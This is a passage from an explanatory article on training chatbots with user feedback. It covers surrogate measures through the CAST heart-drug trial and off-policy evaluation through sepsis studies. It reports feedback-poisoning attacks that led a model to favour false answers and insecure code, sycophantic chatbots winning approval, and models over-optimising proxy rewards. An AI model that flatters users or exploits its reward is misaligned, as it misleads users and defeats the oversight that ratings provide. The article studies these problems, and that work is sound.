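Most of the tests used 2,000 training examples, of which 200 came from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the rate at which the model chose the attacker's false answer rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer checking only for lost ability would have missed the attack.

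The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts and news had no clear effect in sets of up to 5,000 examples. When the attacker supplied half of a set of 10,000, the model gave false answers about the invented animal 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions with just 200 attacker examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. Replacing KTO with DPO reduced the effect to around 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, which seems inconsistent with their description of the two as comparable.

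Honest feedback only slightly weakened the attack. With 100 attacker examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Honest votes on unrelated subjects do little to correct a specific falsehood, so a large user base is a poor defence.

Hillel and colleagues call for closer auditing of user feedback and better ways of cleaning it, and say they have contacted major AI companies. They couldn't test the safeguards those companies already use. If the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, limiting how much any single account can contribute would be a sensible precaution. A developer could also ignore feedback unless many independent users agree, but that would discard honest complaints from small groups along with the malicious votes.

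*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) takes a more mathematical approach, aiming to certify how well a learning system can withstand an attacker who adapts as the system learns. Its experiments included a linear reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and correctness. The model scored each reply with a weighted sum of features, so it was far simpler than a chatbot whose billions of weights all change during training.

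## When a stand-in measure misleads: heart drugs and user engagement

Developers can't easily measure whether a reply helped the user, so they use thumbs-ups, hearts and kept edits as stand-ins. Drug researchers have a similar problem. It can take years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life, so trials often use a surrogate endpoint that can be measured sooner. In 1989 a large trial of heart drugs showed that a treatment can improve the surrogate and still kill patients.

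### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and many survivors have extra beats that begin in the ventricles, the chambers that pump blood out of the heart. Doctors knew that survivors with these extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, they also had a plausible mechanism: extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives.

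The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. In the first phase, doctors looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By the end of March 1989 they had succeeded in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only those 1,727 entered the main phase, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already responded well on the surrogate.

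The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. A fuller count in 1991 covered 1,498 patients.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
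| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so these less serious problems gave no warning. A doctor treating a few such patients would have seen steadier heartbeats and an occasional death, which is not unusual after a heart attack. The harm became clear only by comparison with a placebo group, and even then the investigators could not explain how the drugs caused it.

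The manufacturers had a financial interest in the surrogate. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that Bennett Holman, a philosopher of science, considers the episode a case of massive sponsorship bias. A chatbot company has a similar interest in engagement, which it can sell as well as measure.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors later extended CAST's warning to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. A surrogate can fail for one treatment in one group of patients and still be useful elsewhere. Similarly, a user keeping an AI's edit may be decent evidence that the code works, even though a thumbs-up is weak evidence that medical advice was sound.

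### What a valid surrogate needs

Extra beats can predict death without causing it. A badly damaged heart may cause both, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the damage untreated. That would make the drugs useless, but patients who took them in CAST did worse than those on placebo, so the drugs must also have done harm that the count of extra beats did not capture.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate in 1989. The treatment must affect the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate must predict the true outcome. The most demanding criterion is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, this means

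$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

In words, once you know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they had doesn't help you predict any better how they will do.

User approval of a chatbot can fail this test. Suppose half of the current version's replies help the user, and users approve of 60% of the helpful replies and 30% of the others. The developer has two possible updates. One makes fewer mistakes. The other helps less often but flatters more, which raises approval of both helpful and unhelpful replies by 20 percentage points.

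| Version | Replies that help | Replies users approve of | Approved replies that help | Other replies that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 45% | 67% | 36% |
| Fewer mistakes | 70% | 51% | 82% | 57% |
| More flattery | 40% | 62% | 52% | 21% |

In every version, approved replies are more likely to help than the rest, so approval predicts benefit. But a developer who chose the version with the highest approval would release the flattering one, which is the worst of the three. Checking the correlation again afterwards would not reveal the mistake, because approval would still predict benefit.

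Approval does fail Prentice's criterion. If it captured the whole effect of an update, the share of approved replies that help would be the same in every row, but that share ranges from 52% to 82%. Approval also understates the benefit of the good update, which raises the share of replies that help by 20 percentage points but raises approval by only six.

A thumbs-up cannot strictly meet the criterion, because pressing a button does nothing for the user, whereas extra heartbeats might at least have been a step on the way to death. Approval is only evidence of benefit, and that evidence weakens when the system learns other ways to win approval.

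Medical statisticians often use a more practical test. They check across many past trials whether treatments with a bigger effect on the surrogate also had a bigger effect on the outcome. Meta similarly compared its heart model's scores with the results of ten earlier chatbot versions, but the outcome it used was the rate of hearts, which is another stand-in. The finding that people who give hearts are more likely to return has the same weakness, because returning is also a stand-in. A company could run the medical test on its own past updates if it had measured the benefit to users for enough of them.

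### Do people approve of what serves them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on flattery. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o.

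After the live conversations, people who had talked to the supportive version felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. These percentages compare average answers on seven-point scales. In one of the two experiments with imagined disputes, telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its influence.

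A 9% advantage in ratings is modest, but training can turn a small, consistent advantage into a strong tendency, as the arithmetic for GPT-4o showed. The supportive version was not unusually flattering, either. When Cheng and colleagues tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from the same forum, the models sided with the poster, on average, in 51% of the cases where readers had not.

Some of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of unfair criticism, though. In the live conversations, the instructions given in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title had one version treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treat them as the opposite, whatever the facts. Nobody established who had been at fault in the real conflicts either, so it isn't clear that fewer apologies were a bad thing. The imagined disputes are better evidence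 on that point, because readers had already judged them. In those disputes, support reduced the willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%.

People also act on a chatbot's advice without clearly benefiting from it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better than the control group's.

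Following advice takes more commitment than pressing a thumbs-up, but saying that one followed it may not be a much better sign of benefit. Even in the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which suggests that people used the phrase loosely. General well-being is also a blunt measure, because good advice about a sore knee could help the knee without changing how someone feels about life. Personalised advice did somewhat better than generic advice, as the people who received it followed it more often and reported higher well-being.

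Longer trials give some reason for concern about heavy use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have just talked to it more. The same doubt applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 439 people twice and linked sustained AI companionship to lower well-being.

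*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used a stronger design. The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, and they assigned people to different settings for 20 daily sessions. The relationship-seeking chatbots appealed to people immediately, but that appeal faded while people's attachment to them grew. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. If people come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, return visits are an especially poor guide to whether it is good for them.

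Engagement and benefit can also rise together. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a well-being app for students, who used it on 3.5 days a week although the study required only two. Compared with the control group, they became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging, though both effects were tiny. Not all chatbots keep people coming back. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. Afterwards, 40 of 65 people carried on with the word games, but only 14 of 65 with the chatbot.

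Ratings can miss benefits as well as harms. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared more and less empathetic versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. The empathetic version tended to increase people's step counts more, but they did not consistently rate it higher. The researchers suggest that people may have benefited without consciously noticing the difference. Training on those ratings would have done little to reward the improvement.

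Social media companies have optimised for engagement for much longer. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking algorithm. They asked users about the posts it chose for them and about the newest posts from accounts they followed. The political posts that the algorithm chose expressed anger and showed hostility towards political opponents more often than the newest ones did, and users did not prefer them. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, since people also prefer posts from their own side. Asking users what they want is therefore better than counting clicks, but it has its own biases.

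### Asking later

If people misjudge a reply when they first read it, developers could ask them to rate it again once they have seen the results. This worked in the shopping experiment described earlier, where people rated two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Most conversations don't have such a clear outcome, and the longer developers wait, the more other causes affect the results.

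A trial of a chatbot for people going through a breakup shows the problem. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with the chatbot scored 9.84 points lower on a distress scale a month later, but the control group's score fell too, by 7.26 points. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot, yet a company without a control group would have credited the chatbot with all of it. The chatbot's advantage over the control group was also smaller at one month than at seven days.

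The advantage that remained was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A trial needs roughly 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. A routine chatbot update will usually have a much smaller effect. To detect one a tenth as large, a company would have to follow about 23,000 people in each group for a month. If it released a checkpoint every five hours, it could replace its model 144 times in that month.

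Long-term outcomes are therefore too slow and scarce to be the main training reward for most products, but a company could still use them to check the quick signals. It could keep a random group of users on an older version for several months, compare how they were doing with how users on the newer version were doing, and see which early signals had predicted the difference. It would then train only on those signals and repeat the check as the model changed. The outcome measure would also stay out of training, where the model could learn to exploit it.

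### Better feedback forms

Developers might also learn more from the feedback people give straight away. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to study how companies ask for this feedback. They inspected 40 products with AI features, of which 32 collected feedback. They then had 24 eBay staff evaluate a selection of the feedback forms and tested a new design with 13 eBay users.

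Some of the problems they found would distort training data. Even for simple features, users disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rated the content they had just received or the whole feature. Some users with a serious problem saw the thumbs as only a vote and looked for a way to report the problem instead, so a thumbs-down count will underrepresent the worst failures. Companies usually asked about accuracy and relevance but only sometimes about bias or harm, and they asked for less detail about praise than about complaints.

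Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but adding optional categories, a comment box and a separate way to report problems. They also advise against labelling the thumbs "Helpful" or "Like", which could steer people towards certain kinds of feedback. About half of the test users favoured offering categories for praise as well, and suggested options such as "accurate and relevant text" and "liked the tone". This may be the most useful change for training, because a developer could then reward accuracy without rewarding charm to the same degree.

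The study tested whether the forms were clear and easy to use, not whether the resulting ratings reflected how much users benefited. A better form could help a user explain that a reply ignored half the question. But a user who believes a false answer will tick "accurate" even on a well-designed form.

### Refreshing the proxy with expert judgement

Another option is to let experts correct the reward model during training. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* on two tasks that have no simple right answer. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A weak reward model scored most of the work, and a much stronger language model stood in for a scarce human expert.

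At first, training against the weak reward model also improved the expert's scores. Within a few hundred steps the model was over-optimising, meaning that the proxy reward kept rising while the expert's scores fell. Ye and Benton found this hard to reverse, so in one version of their method they had the expert score about 100 new samples after every 50 training steps. When the scores dropped, they paused training, collected written criticism of the model's latest work, and used it to rewrite the reward model's instructions before resuming. In another version they regularly retrained the reward model on the expert's feedback.

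They measured success against the improvement they could get by having the expert score everything.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No refreshing | 8% of the improvement | 39% |
| New instructions for the reward model | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retraining the reward model | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

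Retraining was clearly the better method. For Haiku, new instructions did no better than stopping at the right moment without refreshing anything.

The form of the feedback mattered a great deal. When Ye and Benton retrained the story-writing reward model on the expert's numerical scores alone, the model began to over-optimise within 200 steps after every refresh. Written criticism without scores worked about as well as criticism and scores together. This suggests that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which carry even less information than a numerical score, would also work poorly, and it strengthens the case for asking users to say what was wrong.

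The study covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and its "expert" was a language model that could grade thousands of samples. Human experts would be slower and disagree more. Their judgement can also be wrong in a way that refreshing cannot fix. Before CAST, expert opinion favoured suppressing extra beats, so a panel of cardiologists asked to approve each prescription would probably have approved the drugs. Experts can catch a model that has begun to exploit its reward, but someone must also check the experts' judgement against patients' or users' outcomes.

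### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

Someone who enjoys flattering replies may object to all these remedies, arguing that they are an adult who said what they liked, and that a company that discounts their rating is claiming to know better. This objection is strongest when the company defines "benefit" as whatever it approves of or whatever reduces its legal risk.

If everyone shares a model, training it on ratings from a user who likes flattery affects the advice that others receive. To protect people who want a frank opinion, a company can leave those ratings out of its training. It can still respect the user's choice by letting them ask for encouragement or choose a warmer personality in the settings.

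A company can also judge replies by the user's own standards. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations, does this by counting an action or value judgement as harmful if it departs from the person's own values. In the clearest cases, people sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, then immediately regretted it. Some said the words hadn't felt like their own. Giving that regret more weight than an earlier thumbs-up puts the user's later judgement ahead of their first impression.

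This answer doesn't cover everyone. When people in the same study had come to believe something false, most expressed continued belief rather than regret, so they would have given the same approval if asked again later. A developer who discounts their ratings does overrule them, and needs independent evidence that the belief is false. Overruling users is easier to defend when they believe a conspiracy theory than when they have decided to leave a partner, because the facts of that decision are uncertain and much depends on what the person values.

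Researchers could test the objection by showing users a flattering and a frank version of the chatbot, explaining how people fared with each, and asking which they would want by default. If most informed users still chose flattery, it would be hard to justify overruling them for their own good. Harm to others would still be a reason to overrule them, because in the disputes that Cheng and colleagues studied, the person owed an apology had no say in how the chatbot was rated.

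## Sepsis treatment rules learned from hospital records

Long follow-up and randomised trials show whether a policy helps people, but they are slow, and some participants receive the worse policy while the trial runs. Hospitals and chatbot companies already hold large records of past decisions and what followed them. Researchers can try to learn a better policy from those records and estimate how well it would work before anyone is exposed to it. Statisticians call this estimation off-policy evaluation, because the data comes from a policy other than the one being judged. Some of the best-known medical work on it concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ damage.

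### The AI Clinician

Sepsis often causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors differ widely in what they give. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used that variation to search for a better treatment policy.

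The researchers started with 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. An algorithm then grouped similar steps into 750 "states". Doctors had 25 possible actions at each step, combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

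The team then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. Those counts give every action in every state a value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the average final reward if the doctor takes that action now and chooses the best available action from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the share of patients who moved to state $s'$, $R(s')$ is the reward on arrival (zero until the patient survives or dies), and $\gamma = 0.99$ slightly discounts later rewards. An action that tends to lead to recovery therefore gets a high value, even if the recovery comes days later. The AI Clinician recommends the action with the highest value in each state. Komorowski and colleagues left out rarely observed transitions so that it could not recommend treatments doctors had rarely tried.

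The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, each grouping patients differently, and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of its value on held-out Boston records. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

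The estimate looks too good, because a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% of the patients in those hospitals did. Halving deaths by adjusting the doses of two existing treatments would be extraordinary. Komorowski and colleagues noted that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduced sepsis deaths had failed.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

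Suppose doctors treating a patient in state $s$ choose action $a$ with probability $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, and the average outcome is then $r(s,a)$. A new policy's average outcome in that state would be

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) \;=\; \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, r(s,a).$$

The two sides are equal because the old probability cancels. But the right-hand side is an average over what doctors did, so researchers can estimate it from records. They multiply each patient's outcome by the ratio, called the importance weight, and average the results.

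Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients. Of those 20, 16 survived, and 56 of the other 80 survived without it. A new policy would give the drug 60% of the time, so each treated patient gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each untreated one 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is (16 × 3 + 56 × 0.5)/100, or 76%, compared with 72% under the old one. The method fails if the new policy favours a treatment the doctors never gave, because there are no outcomes to reweight.

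For a series of decisions, the probability of a patient's whole history $h$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$P_\pi(h) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

The terms marked $p$ describe the patient's condition on arrival and how it responds to each dose. They are the same whichever policy chose the doses, so they cancel when we divide the new probability by the old one. What remains is the product of the weights for the single steps:

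$$w(h) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Products like this quickly become extreme. If a rule recommends exactly one dose at each step, and doctors choose that dose half the time, then after 13 steps only about one patient in 8,192 will have received the recommended treatment throughout. That patient has a weight of 8,192, and everyone else has zero.

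### How many patients are left?

The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted records would be as informative as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals the number of records when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when one weight dwarfs the rest.

A language model's reply is also a series of decisions, one per token. Take 1,000 logged replies, of which 999 are exactly as likely under the new model as under the old one, so their weights are 1. In the remaining reply, the new model gives each of 100 tokens 10% more probability, such as 55% instead of 50%. That is a modest change for any one token, but the weight of the reply is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, and

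$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{(13{,}781 + 999)^2}{13{,}781^2 + 999} \approx 1.15.$$

If users had liked all 1,000 replies, the simple weighted average would give an approval rate of about 1,478%. Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, but a single reply has 93% of the total weight.

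Sepsis records have the same problem. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a similar policy from the Boston data and evaluated it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, a count the researchers call the effective sample size. The formula above would give the same number or a lower one. Those patients' records were also short, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, the evaluation could use only 167 patients.

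Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by assuming that the AI Clinician would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation but adds almost no information. If the other 24 actions share the remaining 1% equally, a dose that differs from the recommendation gets about 1/2,400 of the weight of a matching dose, assuming doctors were equally likely to choose either.

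### The policy of giving no drugs

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 versions, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored better than the doctors did. They argued that the evaluation ignored the hard cases. The doctors' scores include patients who die despite good care, but these deaths barely lower the score of a policy that would have treated those patients differently, because the evaluation gives it almost no weight for them.

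In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that the no-drug policy's score was misleading, because the only patients who match that policy are those healthy enough to need no drugs. They denied that the AI Clinician's score had the same flaw, since the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

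This reply rules out the crudest version of the bias, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician's score is sound. The score still depends mostly on patients whose doctors happened to choose the treatment it recommended, and those patients may have differed from others in ways that affected survival. Komorowski and colleagues also offered the reassurance that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. That may be enough data for a single decision, but if the rate is 5% at every step, only one patient in 8,000 will match the policy for three steps in a row.

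The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is even weaker evidence. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their learned policy, for a policy that chose doses at random, and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients die more often, and they also receive bigger doses, which are far from the recommendations of almost any policy that usually recommends low ones.

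Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the system using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that this was a different model trained on a small part of the data, and that one case proves little. Jeter and colleagues' criticism of the four-hour time steps is stronger. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers on a vasopressor within one step, the average for that step may look normal, and the system could learn that patients with normal blood pressure benefit from the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse, and stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready to direct treatment.

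### Repairs and their costs

Researchers have several ways to keep the weights from becoming extreme. Most of these methods make the estimate vary less from one sample to another (lower variance) but make it somewhat wrong on average (bias).

**Per-step weights.** A reward can't depend on decisions that come after it, so researchers can weight each reward using only the decisions made up to that point. This removes some variance without adding bias. It helps when useful rewards arrive along the way, but does little for sepsis when the only reward is survival at the end. Developers of language models often weight each token by its own ratio alone, so every weight in the example above would be only 1.1. But this ignores any difference in how likely the old and new models were to write the earlier tokens, and the resulting bias grows as the models diverge.

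**Doubly robust estimates.** Here researchers also train a model to predict outcomes. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $r_i$ is the observed outcome and $\hat r$ the predicted one. The first part is what the model predicts for the new policy, and the second uses the weights to correct its errors. In the example with 100 patients, suppose the model predicts survival of 75% with the drug, when the recorded rate was 80%, and correctly predicts 70% without it. The first part gives 73%. One more treated patient survived than the model predicted, and that patient's weight of 3 adds three percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 76%.

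The doubly robust estimate is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the old policy's probabilities are correct. It has less variance than weighting alone because the weights multiply only the outcome model's errors, but huge weights can still dominate it. With little usable data, it can also be too high if the outcome model's predictions are. In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors under the doubly robust estimate, but the advantage disappeared when they used weights without an outcome model.

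Researchers can also cap the weights, which is called clipping. Capping the weight of 13,800 at 10 raises the effective sample size from 1.15 to about 926. But the estimate then describes something between the old model and the new one, and gives too little weight to the replies the new model has come to favour most. The effective sample size doesn't measure this bias.

Researchers may do better to avoid policies that they can't evaluate from the records. Gottesman and colleagues advise them to stay close to what doctors already do and to let a policy offer several reasonable treatments instead of one, so that more patients' recorded treatment matches it. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) applies a similar idea to the reward. Its method rejects any reward that would lead to a policy far from past behaviour or too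 uncertain to evaluate, then finds the acceptable reward closest to the one the designer proposed. One application was a policy for weaning patients off ventilators. The drawback of this caution is that researchers will never find a much better but unfamiliar policy this way.

### What the records leave out

More data would solve the problem of small samples but not hidden confounding. A hidden confounder is something absent from the records that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. For example, a doctor may give a stronger drug to a patient who looks grey and confused. If the record contains only blood pressure and laboratory results, the drug will appear linked to worse outcomes among patients whose records look similar.

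*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses a well-known example, hormone replacement therapy, as a test case. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study, women taking hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the randomised part, investigators stopped the hormone treatment early because heart disease had become more common among the women receiving it.

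Kallus and Zhou's method guards against a stated amount of hidden confounding. Let $\tilde e$ be the chance of treatment estimated from the records, and $e$ the true chance once everything that mattered is taken into account. The researcher chooses a number $\Gamma \ge 1$ and assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. With $\Gamma = 2$, a patient with an estimated 50% chance of treatment might have had a true chance between 33% and 67%, so the patient's weight of 1/0.5 = 2 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3. For each possible policy, the method finds the weights in that range that make the policy look worst compared with a baseline policy. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case.

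Suppose half of a group of apparently identical patients received a drug, 70% of those treated survived, and we know that 60% would survive without it. A standard method would recommend the drug. With $\Gamma = 2$, the worst case gives each death a weight of 3 and each survivor a weight of 1.5, which lowers the survival rate to 54%, so the cautious method keeps the baseline of no drug. With $\Gamma = 1.2$, the worst-case survival rate is 66%, so the cautious method recommends the drug.

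Apart from sampling error, the chosen policy should do no worse than the baseline if the true confounding is within the stated limit. Kallus and Zhou tested this on partly simulated data based on the hormone study. Standard methods learned harmful policies from the confounded records, while theirs could still improve on the baseline. However, the right value of $\Gamma$ can't be determined from the data. If it is set too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is set too high, the method will never recommend a change. The method also covers only a single decision, whereas sepsis treatment involves a series of decisions, and the uncertainty multiplies with each one.

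### When to start vasopressin

Doctors treating septic shock, in which blood pressure stays low despite fluids, usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add another, vasopressin. It isn't clear when they should add it. In a more recent, narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin, then tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

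Each hour, the rule decided only whether to start vasopressin, which is much easier to evaluate than a choice among 25 actions. The reward combined survival with hourly signs such as blood pressure and organ function.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

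The rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors on the reward (95% confidence interval 15 to 52), and patients had 19% lower odds of dying when their care agreed with it. But in the 628 held-out patients from the original hospitals, the interval for the reward was −48 to 129, so the rule could have been much better or much worse than the doctors. The association with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

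Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain away the lower mortality if it made agreement with the rule about 1.46 times as likely and cut the risk of death by the same factor, or roughly a third. Those are modest effects, and the data didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. A more attentive team might also both start vasopressin promptly and save more patients in other ways.

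Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on interpreting such studies, cites a pooled estimate that vasopressin and similar drugs reduce the risk of death by 5%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. It therefore urges caution about the larger effect, but notes that better timing might make the drug more effective than those trials suggest.

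Other records give some reason to avoid starting vasopressin too soon. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Among patients whose care departed from the protocol, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) developed in 47.4% of those who started early and 13.2% of those who should have started but did not. The percentages imply that only 19 patients started early, and the two groups were presumably ill in different ways. Mortality was higher when doctors departed from the protocol (52.6% against 30.6%), but two-thirds of those departures were failures to start vasopressin, so the study could also support using it more often.

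A randomised trial should help settle when to start vasopressin. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, hospitals in the trial encourage doctors to add it when other vasopressors reach a dose equivalent to either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists 2,050 participants and shows that recruitment has ended. The trial will test whether starting earlier is better on average, but not whether the learned rule picks the right hour for each patient.

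A randomised trial also provides some evidence on the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid and more vasopressor. The trial compared early vasopressors with fluids, and a specialist commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted that deaths were more common in the vasopressor group, though not significantly so. A policy tailored to each patient could still do better than either approach, but the result does not support the huge benefit that the records suggested.

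### Doctors using imperfect advice

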